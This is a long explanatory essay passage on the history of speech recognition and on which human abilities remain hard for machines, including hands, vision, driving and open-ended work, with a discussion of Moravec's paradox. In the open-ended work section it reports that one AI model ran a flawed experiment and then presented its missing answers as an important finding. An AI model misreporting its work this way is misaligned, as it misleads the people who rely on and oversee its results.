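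0.002 × 10⁻⁷ = 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ for "I have a stuffy nose", and

0.003 × 10⁻¹⁰ = 3 × 10⁻¹³ for "I have a stuff he knows".

The sensible sentence wins by a factor of almost 700, although it fits the sound less well.

Nobody can count how often people say each possible sentence, because most sentences are new. Jelinek's group instead used an early and very simple language model, which estimated the probability of each word from the two words before it and multiplied these probabilities to estimate the sentence's. If "a stuffy" occurs 1,000 times in a large body of text and "nose" follows it 300 times, the estimate for "nose" is 0.3.

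Pierce was right that a recogniser needs expectations about what people will say. But counts of which words appear next to each other turned out to supply many of those expectations, even though they contain no facts about the things people discuss, such as noses or colds.

### Hidden Markov models

The other factor, P(sound given W), came from hidden Markov models, which represent a word as a chain of states, roughly one for each sound or part of a sound. Software cuts the recording into slices about a hundredth of a second long. From one slice to the next, the model either stays in its current state or moves to the next one, with a fixed probability for each. Each state also has its own probabilities of producing different kinds of slice. The states are called hidden because the recording contains only the slices.

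A toy version has only two kinds of slice, hiss and tone. The word "see" has two states, S and then EE. S produces a hiss with probability 0.9 and a tone with 0.1, while EE produces a hiss with 0.2 and a tone with 0.8. The chance of staying in a state is 0.6 and the chance of moving on is 0.4. If the recording is hiss, hiss, tone, the model could have passed through its states in two ways:

1. S, S, EE has probability 0.9 × (0.6 × 0.9) × (0.4 × 0.8) ≈ 0.156.
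2. S, EE, EE has probability 0.9 × (0.4 × 0.2) × (0.6 × 0.8) ≈ 0.035.

The total for "see" is about 0.19. A model of "us", which uses the same numbers but puts the vowel before the hiss, gives about 0.005, so the recording fits "see" 36 times better. Because a state can repeat, the same model can match both a quick "see" and a drawn-out one.

A training program sets the probabilities. It begins with rough guesses, works out which slices probably belong to which states, uses the result to re-estimate the probabilities, and repeats. People have to supply transcripts but don't have to mark where each sound starts.

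The model treats each slice as depending only on the current state, but neighbouring sounds affect it too. Engineers partly compensated by using separate states for the same sound in different surroundings, such as s before "ee" and s before "oo". IBM's 2017 system still had 32,000 of these states.

By the late 1980s IBM's Tangora took dictation with a vocabulary of about 20,000 words, but the speaker had to pause after each word. In 1997 Dragon Systems, which Baker had founded with his wife Janet, began selling a program that let people dictate without pausing. Then progress slowed. The essay *Rest in Peas* (2010) declared speech recognition dead, arguing that accuracy had "flat-lined in 2001" without reaching human levels.

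### Counting the errors

The usual measure of accuracy is the word error rate. Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Text Benchmarking Methodology* gives it as

(substitutions + insertions + deletions) / words in the reference transcript,

where the reference is a transcript that people have checked. Suppose someone says "please send the blue boxes to my office on Monday", which is ten words, and the machine writes "please send blue boxes to my old office on Sunday". It has one wrong word (Sunday), one missing word (the) and one added word (old), so the rate is 3/10, or 30%. Because added words count, a very bad transcript can score above 100%.

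The measure gives a missing "the" the same weight as a wrong day. It also depends on the reference transcript, and careful people sometimes disagree about what someone said.

### Neural networks take over

Around 2010 researchers began to replace part of the hidden Markov system with deep neural networks, which have many layers. The network took several consecutive slices of sound and estimated how probable each state was, while the chain of states and the language model stayed as before. Frank Seide, Gang Li and Dong Yu at Microsoft reported in 2011 that a deep network cut the error rate on one set of telephone conversations from 27.4% to 18.5%. Faster chips and more recordings had made training such networks practical.

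The later systems borrowed a little from biology. Microsoft's engineers, for example, knew that neighbouring neurons in the brain's hearing area tend to be active together. They arranged a layer of 512 artificial units in a 16 by 32 grid and penalised differences in activity between neighbours during training. Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016) report in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* that this removed 5 to 10% of the errors in some early systems. The rest of the design owed much more to statistics than to neuroscience.

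### Did machines match people in 2016?

Xiong and colleagues claimed that their system had matched human accuracy in transcribing telephone conversations. They tested it on two standard collections of recordings: Switchboard, in which strangers discuss a set topic, and CallHome, in which friends and relatives talk about whatever they like. To measure human accuracy, the team added the recordings to the weekly work of a commercial transcription firm without telling the transcribers that this was a test. One person transcribed each clip and a second corrected the transcript.

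IBM's researchers doubted the human figures and ran their own test, reported in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017). They hired three transcribers who had done well on earlier projects, taught them the conventions of the reference transcripts, and had a fourth check their work. The results differed most on CallHome.

| Transcriber | Switchboard | CallHome |
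|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's system | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| Professionals in Microsoft's test | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| IBM's system | 5.5% | 10.3% |
| Best transcriber in IBM's test | 5.1% | 6.8% |

Saon and colleagues thought parity was within reach on Switchboard but a "distant dream" on CallHome. They did not claim to have reached it, although people often list IBM with Microsoft as having done so. They pointed out that 36 of the 40 Switchboard test speakers appeared in the training recordings, so a system could have learned their voices.

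Stolcke and Droppo (2017), of Microsoft, gave a good answer to the point about familiar voices in *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription*. Their system made more errors on the four unfamiliar speakers, 7.5% against 5.9%. But human transcribers, who had not trained on any of these voices, showed almost the same difference, 7.7% against 6.0%, so those four speakers were probably just harder to follow.

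Stolcke and Droppo also questioned what "human" accuracy should mean. An often-quoted human error rate of 4% came from a "personal communication" with no supporting data. IBM's transcribers made roughly 12 to 18 listening passes and, on CallHome, could hear the whole conversation. Microsoft's transcribers heard isolated clips, as Microsoft's system did. More transcribers, or transcribers who could confer, would presumably do better still.

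At a conference, the pair showed visitors the human and machine versions of sentences that contained mistakes, next to the correct text. Visitors picked out the human version in 188 of 353 trials, or 53%, which is not reliably better than guessing. But the machine often confused "uh", which signals that a speaker wants to go on, with "uh-huh", which tells the other person to go on, and people rarely did.

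In August 2017 Microsoft announced a system with an error rate of 5.1% on Switchboard, the same as IBM's best human transcriber. The claim that machines had matched people was therefore made slightly too early, but it proved correct for telephone conversations between strangers. For conversations between relatives, it was correct only in comparison with transcribers who worked quickly and without context.

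### End-to-end training and Whisper

The systems of 2016 still had separate parts for sounds, pronunciations and word sequences. End-to-end training replaces them with one network that learns to turn sound directly into text. This is difficult partly because a recording has far more slices than its transcript has letters. In 2006, Alex Graves and colleagues introduced a method called connectionist temporal classification, in which the network outputs a letter or a blank for each slice. The program then merges repeated letters and deletes the blanks, so "hh–e–ll–loo", where each dash is a blank, becomes "hello". The blank between the two groups of l's preserves the double letter. During training, the program adds up the probabilities of every output that reduces to the correct text, so nobody has to mark which slice belongs to which letter.

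OpenAI released Whisper in 2022. One half of its network encodes up to 30 seconds of sound. The other half writes the text piece by piece, basing each piece on both the sound and the text already written, so it includes its own language model. Alec Radford and colleagues trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet with matching text. About 117,000 of those hours were in 96 languages other than English, and another 125,000 paired foreign speech with English translations. Whisper did fairly well on many collections of recordings it had not trained on, whereas earlier systems often did well only on recordings like those in their training data.

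A network that writes plausible text can also write words that nobody spoke. Allison Koenecke and colleagues reported in 2024 that about 1% of the Whisper transcripts they examined contained invented phrases or sentences. Whisper's accuracy also depends heavily on how a long recording is divided. In *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues*, Beck, Beranek and colleagues (2026) tested a later version, Whisper Large v3, on role-played customer calls. Its error rate was 10.7% when people divided the recordings by hand, but 42.9% when a program cut them every 30 seconds. Qwen3-ASR 1.7B, a newer model from the Chinese company Alibaba, had error rates of 7.9% and 7.8% in the same two tests, so not all such systems have this weakness.

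### Error rates in 2026

The best systems now make few mistakes on clear English. In late 2026 the lowest error rate on Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Text AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* was 1.7%, and several other systems scored close to 2%. Half of the score comes from speech addressed to voice assistants, and the rest from speeches in the European Parliament and company earnings calls. Some general-purpose models do nearly as well as specialized ones. The Decoder's *ElevenLabs and Google dominate Artificial Analysis' updated speech-to-text benchmark* reported early in 2026 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 2.9%, although Google had not trained it specifically for transcription.

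*Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares speech recognition systems on recordings that include business meetings and audiobooks. As of March 2026, the lowest average error rate was 5.42% for English clips of up to 30 seconds and 7.32% for longer recordings. These rates can't be compared with the 5.1% of IBM's best transcriber, because the recordings are different and harder recordings produce higher error rates.

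Machines transcribe speech much faster than people do. IBM's transcribers needed 12 to 14 hours for a first pass through one hour of conversation. The fastest program that Srivastav and colleagues list transcribes an hour of audio in about half a second when it processes many clips together, with an error rate of 8.96%.

Public tests can also overstate how well the systems perform. In *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* (2026), Hugging Face explains that it added private recordings to its leaderboard because developers could tune their models to the public ones. It describes scripted American speech as often "saturated", meaning that scores have little room left to improve. Appen, which supplied some of the private recordings, found that conversation was much harder than scripted speech.

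Transcripts with similar error rates can also differ in how useful they are. *Voice Code Bench joins the Open ASR Leaderboard* (Zhong and Bezzam, 2026) describes a test with 1,482 values that must be exactly right, such as phone numbers and file names. Whisper Large v3 and a model from Nvidia both had word error rates near 10%, but Whisper transcribed 87% of the values correctly and the Nvidia model only 79%.

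### Several people in one room

When two people talk at once, their voices add together in the recording, and a recognizer has to separate them as well as identify the words. Distance makes this harder, because a microphone across the room picks up echoes along with the voice. The CHiME contests test recognizers under these conditions. In 2020 they used recordings of real dinner parties, and the best entries still got about three words in ten wrong, even when the organizers supplied the times at which each person spoke. In a 2024 contest on office meetings, which also counted words credited to the wrong speaker as errors, the winning system's error rate was above 20% with one microphone and roughly half that with several.

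Newer systems have probably improved on this, but the popular leaderboards provide little evidence. Hugging Face wrote in May 2026 that it was still looking into tests that better reflect noisy surroundings. Artificial Analysis has begun to measure how often systems attribute words to the wrong speaker. People also struggle to understand speech in a noisy room, so a fair comparison would need human listeners to hear the same recordings.

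### Accents, dialects and atypical speech

In 2020 Koenecke and colleagues tested commercial systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with Black and white Americans. The average error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Those systems are now out of date, but later tests have found similar, smaller gaps.

Beck and colleagues recorded new calls in 14 English accents and ran 12 freely available models on them. The average error rate was 7.1% for General American and 10.1% for African American Vernacular English, a dialect with its own grammar and pronunciation. The most accurate model had error rates of 5.0% and 7.2% on the same two accents. Australian English had the lowest average error rate, 6.2%, and Singaporean English had the highest, 14.8%. The rates for Chinese and Scottish accents were almost as high. Each accent had only 10 to 16 speakers,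 so a few unusually clear or unclear voices could have shifted these averages.

Speech recognizers have difficulty with African American English partly because of its sounds. A speaker may drop the last consonant of "cold", which then resembles "coal". *Automatic Speech Recognition of African American English* (2025) cites earlier work that found dropped consonants of this kind were the most frequent feature behind recognition errors for the dialect. Training material matters too. For *Self-supervised Speech Representations Still Struggle with African American Vernacular English* (2024), researchers trained recognizers on 100 hours of audiobooks, in which common features of the dialect's grammar are rare.

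Racial gaps in accuracy can be wider outside the laboratory. *Decoding disparities* (Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues, 2024) studied patients talking with nurses at home. One Amazon system had a median error rate of 50% for Black patients and 33% for white patients, according to the review *Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era*. Both rates are far too high for a medical record.

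According to the same review, general-purpose systems need special adaptation for dysarthria, unclear speech that results from weak or poorly controlled muscles. In 2021, Jordan Green and colleagues at Google reported on adapted systems for 432 people with speech disorders, who had each recorded at least 300 short phrases. A general system had a median error rate of 31% on their speech. Systems adjusted to each person had a rate of 4.6%, lower than that of human listeners. However, the adjusted systems had the advantage of training on each person's voice, similar to the familiarity a relative or carer would have, and the test covered only short phrases.

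### Less common languages

Some systems now cover far more languages than any person speaks, and Srivastav and colleagues list one from Meta that handles 1,676. Accuracy varies with the language and the kind of speech. Microsoft reports an average error rate of 5.2% across 60 languages in *MAI-Transcribe-2 is the fastest, most accurate and cheapest speech recognition model* (2026), but the speakers in the test were reading sentences from Wikipedia. On real conversations in 22 languages other than English, the best of 15 commercial systems had an error rate of 10.6%, according to Humyn Labs (2026), a company that sells voice data.

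Speech recognition systems can make far more errors on a regional variety than on the standard one. In a test with over 35,000 speakers, the best systems had error rates below 10% on standard Hindi but between 20 and 30% on varieties such as Bhojpuri, which tens of millions of people speak (Shivam, 2026, *Global AI models struggles with Indian languages and dialects*). Speakers of these varieties understand one another, so the sounds carry enough information. A shortage of suitable recordings is a more likely cause of the errors, though more audio has not yet solved the problem. The Indian company Sarvam AI trained its Saaras V3 model on more than a million hours of audio and still reported an error rate of about 19.3% on ten of India's most popular languages (Shivam, 2026, *Saaras V3 beats Gemini, GPT-4o on Indian speech benchmarks, says Sarvam AI*).

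### How much speech does a child hear?

Recordings from small devices in children's clothing suggest that a young American child hears roughly 12,000 words a day from adults nearby. At 200 words a minute, that is an hour of speech a day, or about 1,800 hours by the fifth birthday. Whisper was trained on 680,000 hours of audio, about 370 times as much. Even if a child heard five hours of speech a day, Whisper's total would be about 75 times as much.

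Whisper and children learn from different kinds of information, as well as different amounts of speech. Whisper's training audio came with text, while a child has to discover that speech contains words. But a child can see what people are talking about, ask questions and watch what happens after someone speaks. By five, most children understand much of what they hear, although few could write it down. Whisper can transcribe dozens of languages, on subjects from cookery to company law.

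A narrower system needs far less audio. Saon and colleagues trained the sound-recognizing part of IBM's system on 1,975 hours, close to the estimate for a five-year-old. The system's error rate on Switchboard came within half a percentage point of their best human transcriber's. The training recordings had transcripts, and such systems also learn from written text. Stolcke and Droppo list news broadcasts and web pages among the sources for Microsoft's language models.

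Transcripts can be scarce too, if there is plenty of untranscribed speech. In 2020 Alexei Baevski and colleagues at Facebook trained a network, wav2vec 2.0, on 53,000 hours of speech without any text. They hid parts of the sound and trained the network to pick out what belonged there. They then trained it on ten minutes of transcribed speech. With the help of a separate language model, it had an error rate of 4.8% on clearly read audiobooks. Its training still used about 30 times as much speech as a five-year-old has heard, and audiobooks are much easier to recognise than family conversation at dinner.

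## Which human abilities are still hard for machines, and why?

By late 2026, after decades of engineering work on both abilities, robots had outrun the fastest sprinters and software transcribed clear English with about two errors per hundred words. Machines are still worse than people at some other tasks. Robots are clumsy with everyday objects, and driverless taxis enter roadworks. The best AI models make mistakes about pictures that most people would not make, and AI systems with expert knowledge produce reports that an employer would send back.

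### Hands

The usual robot hand is still a pair of parallel fingers that open and close, a design from the 1960s. Many laboratories have built hands with jointed fingers. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), writes that none of them is strong and durable enough for industrial use. He also thinks that the training method most companies use will not make robots dexterous. They train a neural network on videos of people's hands, or on recordings of people steering the robot remotely. His argument runs roughly as follows:

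1. Machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text because people already had good ways of recording them, and engineers knew how to prepare the recordings for a network.
2. Human dexterity depends on a rich sense of touch.
3. Nobody has a comparable way of recording, storing and replaying touch.
4. Training on videos therefore leaves out information that dexterity requires.

As evidence for premise 2, Brooks describes two films from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden. In one, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, her fingertips have been numbed with an anaesthetic, and she repeatedly fails to grasp a match and takes about four times as long. The hairless skin of a hand contains about 17,000 touch receptors, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. Certain nerve endings there detect the faint vibration of an object starting to slip.

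The films show that touch makes a large difference to speed. They don't show that dexterity is impossible without it, because the woman eventually lit the match. But she had a lifetime of practice with working fingertips and could still feel forces in her muscles, so a robot with only cameras would be worse off than she was.

Brooks predicted that the first profitable use of humanoid robots with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. Fortune (2025) reports that he also expects the successful "humanoids" in 15 years to have wheels and several arms. He has a commercial interest in the subject, since his company builds wheeled robots for warehouses.

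Robots have since improved. Brooks mentions a list of 15 chores by his colleague Benjie Holson that any eight-year-old can do, such as hanging up a shirt with one sleeve inside out. Within a few months, the company Physical Intelligence had trained robots with two-fingered grippers to do several of them, including washing a greasy frying pan. General-purpose AI models have also begun to control robots. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, compared with 27.6% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic's statement that the model worked from camera images and did better than most systems designed specifically to control robots. Fable 5.2 also controlled real robots that solved a puzzle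 cube and unscrewed a bottle cap.

These results suggest that robots can do more with cameras than Brooks expected. The results are weaker evidence about fine dexterity, because simulated objects behave more predictably than real ones such as a wet sock, and a video of successes doesn't show how often a robot fails.

Few robots do general housework. Robot vacuum cleaners have worked in homes since 2002, but they have no hands. In October 2025 the company 1X began taking orders for a household humanoid and planned to have remote operators guide it through chores it had not learned. Scientific American describes most humanoids as still learning from human operators or in simulators. It also quotes Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips used to train such robots, as saying in March 2025 that the problem was "a few-years-away".

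### Sight

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 AI models on 544 questions that most people can answer easily. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in groups of four close variants.

The five best models answered 96 to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. But when Kelly and colleagues required a model to be right consistently, across repeated tries and close variants, the average for those five fell to 85.8%. Some drop is inevitable, because a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will get four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time (0.97⁴). A person would also make occasional mistakes, but someone who relies on a model to read a thousand forms needs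 to know how often it gets easy ones wrong.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text. The exam can't show how often models misread pictures in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of five models had answered wrongly in the spring of 2026.

In other tests, too, models have more trouble seeing than reasoning. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) classifies 8,573 failures by 24 models on visual puzzles. Of these, 53% were errors about what was visible, 41% were errors about what the picture implied, and only 5% were errors of abstract reasoning. *TuringSpace* (2026) examines 380 failures by three of the strongest models and attributes 152 of them to misjudged depth. For example, a model asked to rank glasses by how much water they held put the nearest one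 first because it looked largest. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), all eight models failed 461 of the 2,876 questions in all three attempts, though this count excludes GPT-6 Astra, a stronger model added later.

Machines don't do worse than people on every visual task, however. *FlowBench* (2026) includes questions about where objects are after something in a scene has moved. On questions about whether objects were within a certain distance, people answered 71.3% correctly and GPT-6 Astra answered 85.6% correctly. People often answered as if nothing had moved. The comparison is only approximate because the people and the models answered different sets of questions, but the 14-point gap makes it hard to say that machines are bad at spatial perception in general.

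### Driving

Most adults learn to drive within months. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project in 2009, now gives more than half a million driverless taxi rides a week. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American organization funded by insurers, compared about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles with human driving in the same cities. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people.

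Crash rates are hard to compare because driverless-car companies have to report scrapes that an ordinary driver would never mention. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than human drivers* reports that researchers reviewed 736 incidents involving several companies and judged that a human driver would probably have reported only 22% of them to the police. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, although the sample there was small. The study did not cover motorways.

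Many crashes involving Waymo cars were other drivers' fault. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviews 78 crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit a Waymo car from behind. The Waymo cars' own mistakes mostly came from excessive caution. One car wrongly entered a motorway and stopped in a traffic lane, and another driver crashed while trying to get round it.

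On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that three of the cars had driven into a section of road closed for construction and another had tried to get around police cars holding back traffic. Nobody was hurt. Waymo had changed its cars after similar incidents in May, but the problem continued, and the company paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. Waymo's own analysis of 270 million miles had found 82% fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers.

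The record and the ban are compatible because a crash rate averages over mostly ordinary miles. A person who has never seen police cars weaving across a motorway to slow the traffic will probably work out what they are doing, but Waymo's cars did not, at least on that occasion. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, also told Sataua that remote staff help cars that have trouble, so people are partly responsible for the safety record.

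### Open-ended work

AI models do well on examinations but less well at jobs. The research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks that its own staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results as it would grade an employee's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reports that the two best models met 65% of the requirements on average. They did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that call for judgement. One model ran an experiment with so little room for answers that 22% of the runs produced none, then reported the missing answers as an important finding. Another received many examples of Epoch's style but still produced a cluttered chart where an Epoch designer had drawn a simple one.

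A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that newer models still did not meet the standard on any task. But Epoch had already dropped one task, making basic charts, because a model could usually do it acceptably on the first attempt.

Machines show a similar pattern in freelance work, at a lower level. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the Remote Labor Index, which tests machines on commissioned projects such as architectural drawings and videos. A machine succeeds only when judges consider its work at least as good as the professional's. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 464* that the best score rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026, so machines were improving quickly but still failed at most of these projects.

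### Moravec's paradox

Some people now consider the best models close to artificial general intelligence (AGI). One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* uses the word "almost", but it defines AGI by intellectual tasks that people can do on a computer, which excludes physical tasks such as folding a shirt.

The roboticist Hans Moravec described this division in *Mind Children* (1988), writing that it was fairly easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but difficult or impossible to give them "the skills of a one-year-old when it comes to perception and mobility". Moravec's paradox is the observation that skills people find effortless, such as seeing and walking, were often harder for machines than skills people find difficult. Using hands and interpreting pictures fit this pattern well, but open-ended work does not, since planning a research project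 is hard for people too. Researchers have proposed several explanations, and the histories of walking and speech recognition help to distinguish between them.

Moravec's explanation was evolution. Animals have been sensing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has refined the parts of the brain that do it. He thought that abstract reasoning was perhaps less than 100,000 years old and that people were not yet very good at it. On this view, seeing feels easier than algebra because a large and efficient part of the brain handles it without our noticing, whereas we do algebra with parts that evolved for something else.

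This explains why the effort a task takes people is a poor guide to how hard it is for machines, but it explains less well the order in which machines acquired abilities. Walking is far older than speech, so by this reasoning engineers should have found speech much easier, but both took decades. Driving also took decades, though it is little more than a century old, but it relies on older skills such as sight. A long evolutionary history doesn't always make an ability hard to reproduce, either. Birds have been flying for about 150 million years, and aeroplanes became faster than any bird within a few decades of their invention.

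### Rules that nobody can state

The philosopher Michael Polanyi offered a different reason, which he summed up in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) with the remark that "we can know more than we can tell". One of his examples was riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers towards that side, and the resulting turn pushes the bicycle upright. The radius of the turn that balances a given lean is

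r = v² / (g tan θ),

where v is the speed, θ is the angle of lean and g is 9.81 metres per second squared. At a lean of 5 degrees, a cyclist moving at 4 metres per second needs a turn with a radius of about 19 metres. At 2 metres per second the radius is less than 5 metres, so the turn has to be four times as sharp. Cyclists follow this rule without knowing it, and knowing it would not help a beginner much.

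Programmers can't write rules for a skill that nobody can describe. This explains much of the early difficulty with speech and with walking on rough ground, where engineers kept adding rules and finding exceptions. Results improved after they switched to methods that learn from examples or from trial and error, because these don't need anyone to state the rules.

Polanyi's explanation does not by itself account for which abilities are still hard for machines. Mathematicians can't fully explain how they choose a promising idea, yet machines proved major theorems in 2026. One difference is how easily success can be scored. Software can check a formal proof, and a simulator can measure how fast a robot ran, so a training program can reward success millions of times without human help. No program can reliably tell whether a chart is cluttered or a research plan is worth the money. As Hong and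 colleagues point out, the usual tests of AI are often limited to tasks that are easy to grade. Even when engineers no longer need to specify how a task is done, they have trouble designing a reward for it if people can't state what counts as good work.

### Was computing power too small?

Moravec also thought that computers had been too slow, and he tried to calculate by how much. His 1998 paper *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* starts its version of the calculation with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because scientists understood its work well enough to compare it with a program's.

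1. The retina reports on about a million small regions of the image, mostly on edges and movement, about ten times a second.
2. An efficient vision program needs about 100 computer instructions to detect one edge or movement.
3. Matching the retina therefore takes 10⁶ × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions a second.
4. The whole brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. If the rest of it does as much work for its size, matching the brain takes 10⁹ × 10⁵ = 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

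For decades, AI researchers mostly used computers that carried out about a million instructions a second. At that speed, a computer would need 100 seconds to do the edge and movement calculations that the retina does for a single image in a tenth of a second. In 1979 Moravec's robot, the Stanford Cart, took about five hours to cross a room full of chairs, because it stopped after every metre or so to process its pictures.

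The last step is the weakest, because the retina is unusual tissue and nobody knows whether the rest of the brain does a similar amount of useful calculation per cubic centimetre. Joe Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) compares several methods of estimation, one of which counts signals. The brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and each receives an average of 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes a second in total. If a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to reproduce the effect of each spike, matching the brain takes 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second.

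| | Operations a second |
|---|---|
| Typical computer in AI research around 1980 | 10⁶ |
| Moravec's estimate for the retina | 10⁹ |
| Moravec's estimate for the brain | 10¹⁴ |
| Carlsmith's estimate from spikes | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| One Nvidia H100 chip, at low precision | About 10¹⁵ |

Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ operations a second would more likely than not be enough to perform the brain's tasks, given the right software, and that the chance of needing more than 10²¹ was less than 10%. His figures allow for any suitable method, so they can be lower than the requirements for emulating the brain's neurons. Instructions and arithmetic operations are also slightly different units, but that matters little when the estimates differ by factors of thousands.

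A shortage of computing power explains much of the difficulty machines had in the past. Deep networks for speech became practical around 2010 partly because chips had become faster. The four-legged robot ANYmal learned to walk in about four hours of simulation on a personal computer. Even if that computer did only 10¹¹ operations a second, a cautious estimate, a computer from 1980 would have needed about 46 years for the same training. Although learning to balance by trial and error required a fast computer, balancing itself did not, since Marc Raibert's hopping machines did it with the computers of the 1980s.

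A lack of computing power is a less convincing explanation for what remains difficult. A single chip now has ten times the computing power Moravec estimated for a whole brain, and companies use many thousands of chips to train one model. Unless the computing power needed to match the brain is near the top of Carlsmith's range, robots' hands must be clumsy for some other reason.

### The supply of examples

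Brooks's argument about touch suggests that one such reason is a lack of recorded data. People had put trillions of words online before anyone trained a large language model, and the internet also supplied the transcribed speech that Whisper learned from. No comparable archive existed of what hands feel or how legs move, but ANYmal could practise leg movements in a simulator instead.

Hands could benefit from simulation in the same way. In 2019 OpenAI trained a robot hand to turn the faces of a Rubik's cube, using the equivalent of about 13,000 years of simulated practice. The real hand had no touch sensors on its fingertips, and it solved the cube in only about 20% of trials from the hardest starting positions. Simulation can therefore partly replace recordings of touch, but hands are harder to simulate well than feet because they handle cloth, string, fruit and wet plates, which bend, slip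 and squash, while feet mostly touch the ground.

Researchers are also trying to record touch. Brooks describes a device from Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT that fixes a robot hand about 10 centimetres from a person's hand. The person moves the robot's fingers by moving their own and feels some of the forces on the robot's joints, while sensors in its fingers and palm record the contact. If the shortage of data is the main obstacle, projects like this should produce large improvements within a few years, and that explanation will look weaker if they don't.

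The same explanation fits Waymo's troubles. Its cars have driven more miles than any person could in hundreds of lifetimes, but even that much driving can include very few examples of the situations that matter, such as police blockades.

Pictures fit this explanation less well, because the internet has billions of them. The models may make errors about depth because captions leave out what everyone can see. A caption might name a wine glass but would rarely mention that it is nearer to the camera than the one beside it. However, the same models succeed at judging distances in *FlowBench*, which suggests that they learn about space somehow.

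### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, gave a different kind of explanation in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that AI researchers have repeatedly tried to build their own knowledge into programs, which helps at first, but that general methods that can use ever more computing power, such as search and learning, have done better in the long run. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He called the lesson bitter because researchers like to think that their understanding of a subject makes the program work.

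The histories of speech recognition and walking mostly support Sutton's essay, since learning replaced hand-written rules in both. But Harpy succeeded in the 1970s by combining an extensive search with a grammar that people had written, and walking robots still learn from rewards that people design.

Brooks replied to Sutton within a week that the celebrated successes had relied partly on human knowledge, and he repeats the objection in his essay on dexterity. Speech systems usually received sound that engineers had already divided into short frames and frequency bands, using techniques developed for telephones. Networks for labelling images applied the same pattern detector across the whole picture, an arrangement researchers borrowed from studies of the visual cortex in cats and monkeys. Language models receive text in ready-made pieces. Brooks infers that learning dexterity will need an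 equally careful design for touch.

He is right about the history, but later systems have needed less of this help. The speech network wav2vec 2.0 worked from the raw sound wave. In 2020 Google researchers showed that a network that simply cuts an image into squares could match older designs if it trained on enough pictures. The built-in structure seems to matter more for reducing the data a network needs than for making learning possible. That makes it more valuable for touch, where data are scarce, but not necessarily essential.

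Thezvi reports that after Fable 5.2 became much better at controlling robots, an Anthropic employee wrote that robotics would "fall to the bitter lesson too". The improvement is some evidence for this, because the model was not designed mainly for robots. But Sutton's lesson is about which methods eventually win, not how soon, and a general method still needs data to learn from.

### Does the paradox predict anything?

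The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that nobody has properly tested Moravec's paradox and that it rests on selected examples. Suppose there are 100 tasks, and difficulty for people is unrelated to difficulty for machines. About 25 tasks will be easy for both, 25 hard for both, 25 easy only for people and 25 easy only for machines. Researchers pay little attention to tasks that are easy for both, because they were automated long ago, or to tasks that are hard for both, because nobody expects to automate them soon. In the remaining 50, whatever is easy for people is hard for machines, so the paradox would appear even though the two kinds of difficulty are unrelated.

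The paradox is also of little help in forecasting, because it does not specify which effortless human skill machines will acquire next, or when. After a machine succeeds, anyone can explain the success by saying that the skill was less like perception than it had seemed.

Defenders can reply that Moravec was correcting a real mistake. In 1966, for example, an MIT group planned to build a substantial part of a visual system as a summer project. People expected seeing to be simple because it felt simple. They were wrong if the effort we feel is a poor guide to how hard a task is for a machine, and that would be true even in the imaginary set of 100 tasks.

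This reply defends the paradox as a warning, but not as a way to predict when machines will gain particular abilities. Someone who had used it to make such predictions in 2015, when robots were falling over at doorways, would have expected machines to prove famous theorems long before they could outrun a person, but machines did both in 2026.

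## Does a machine that matches human performance have the same ability?

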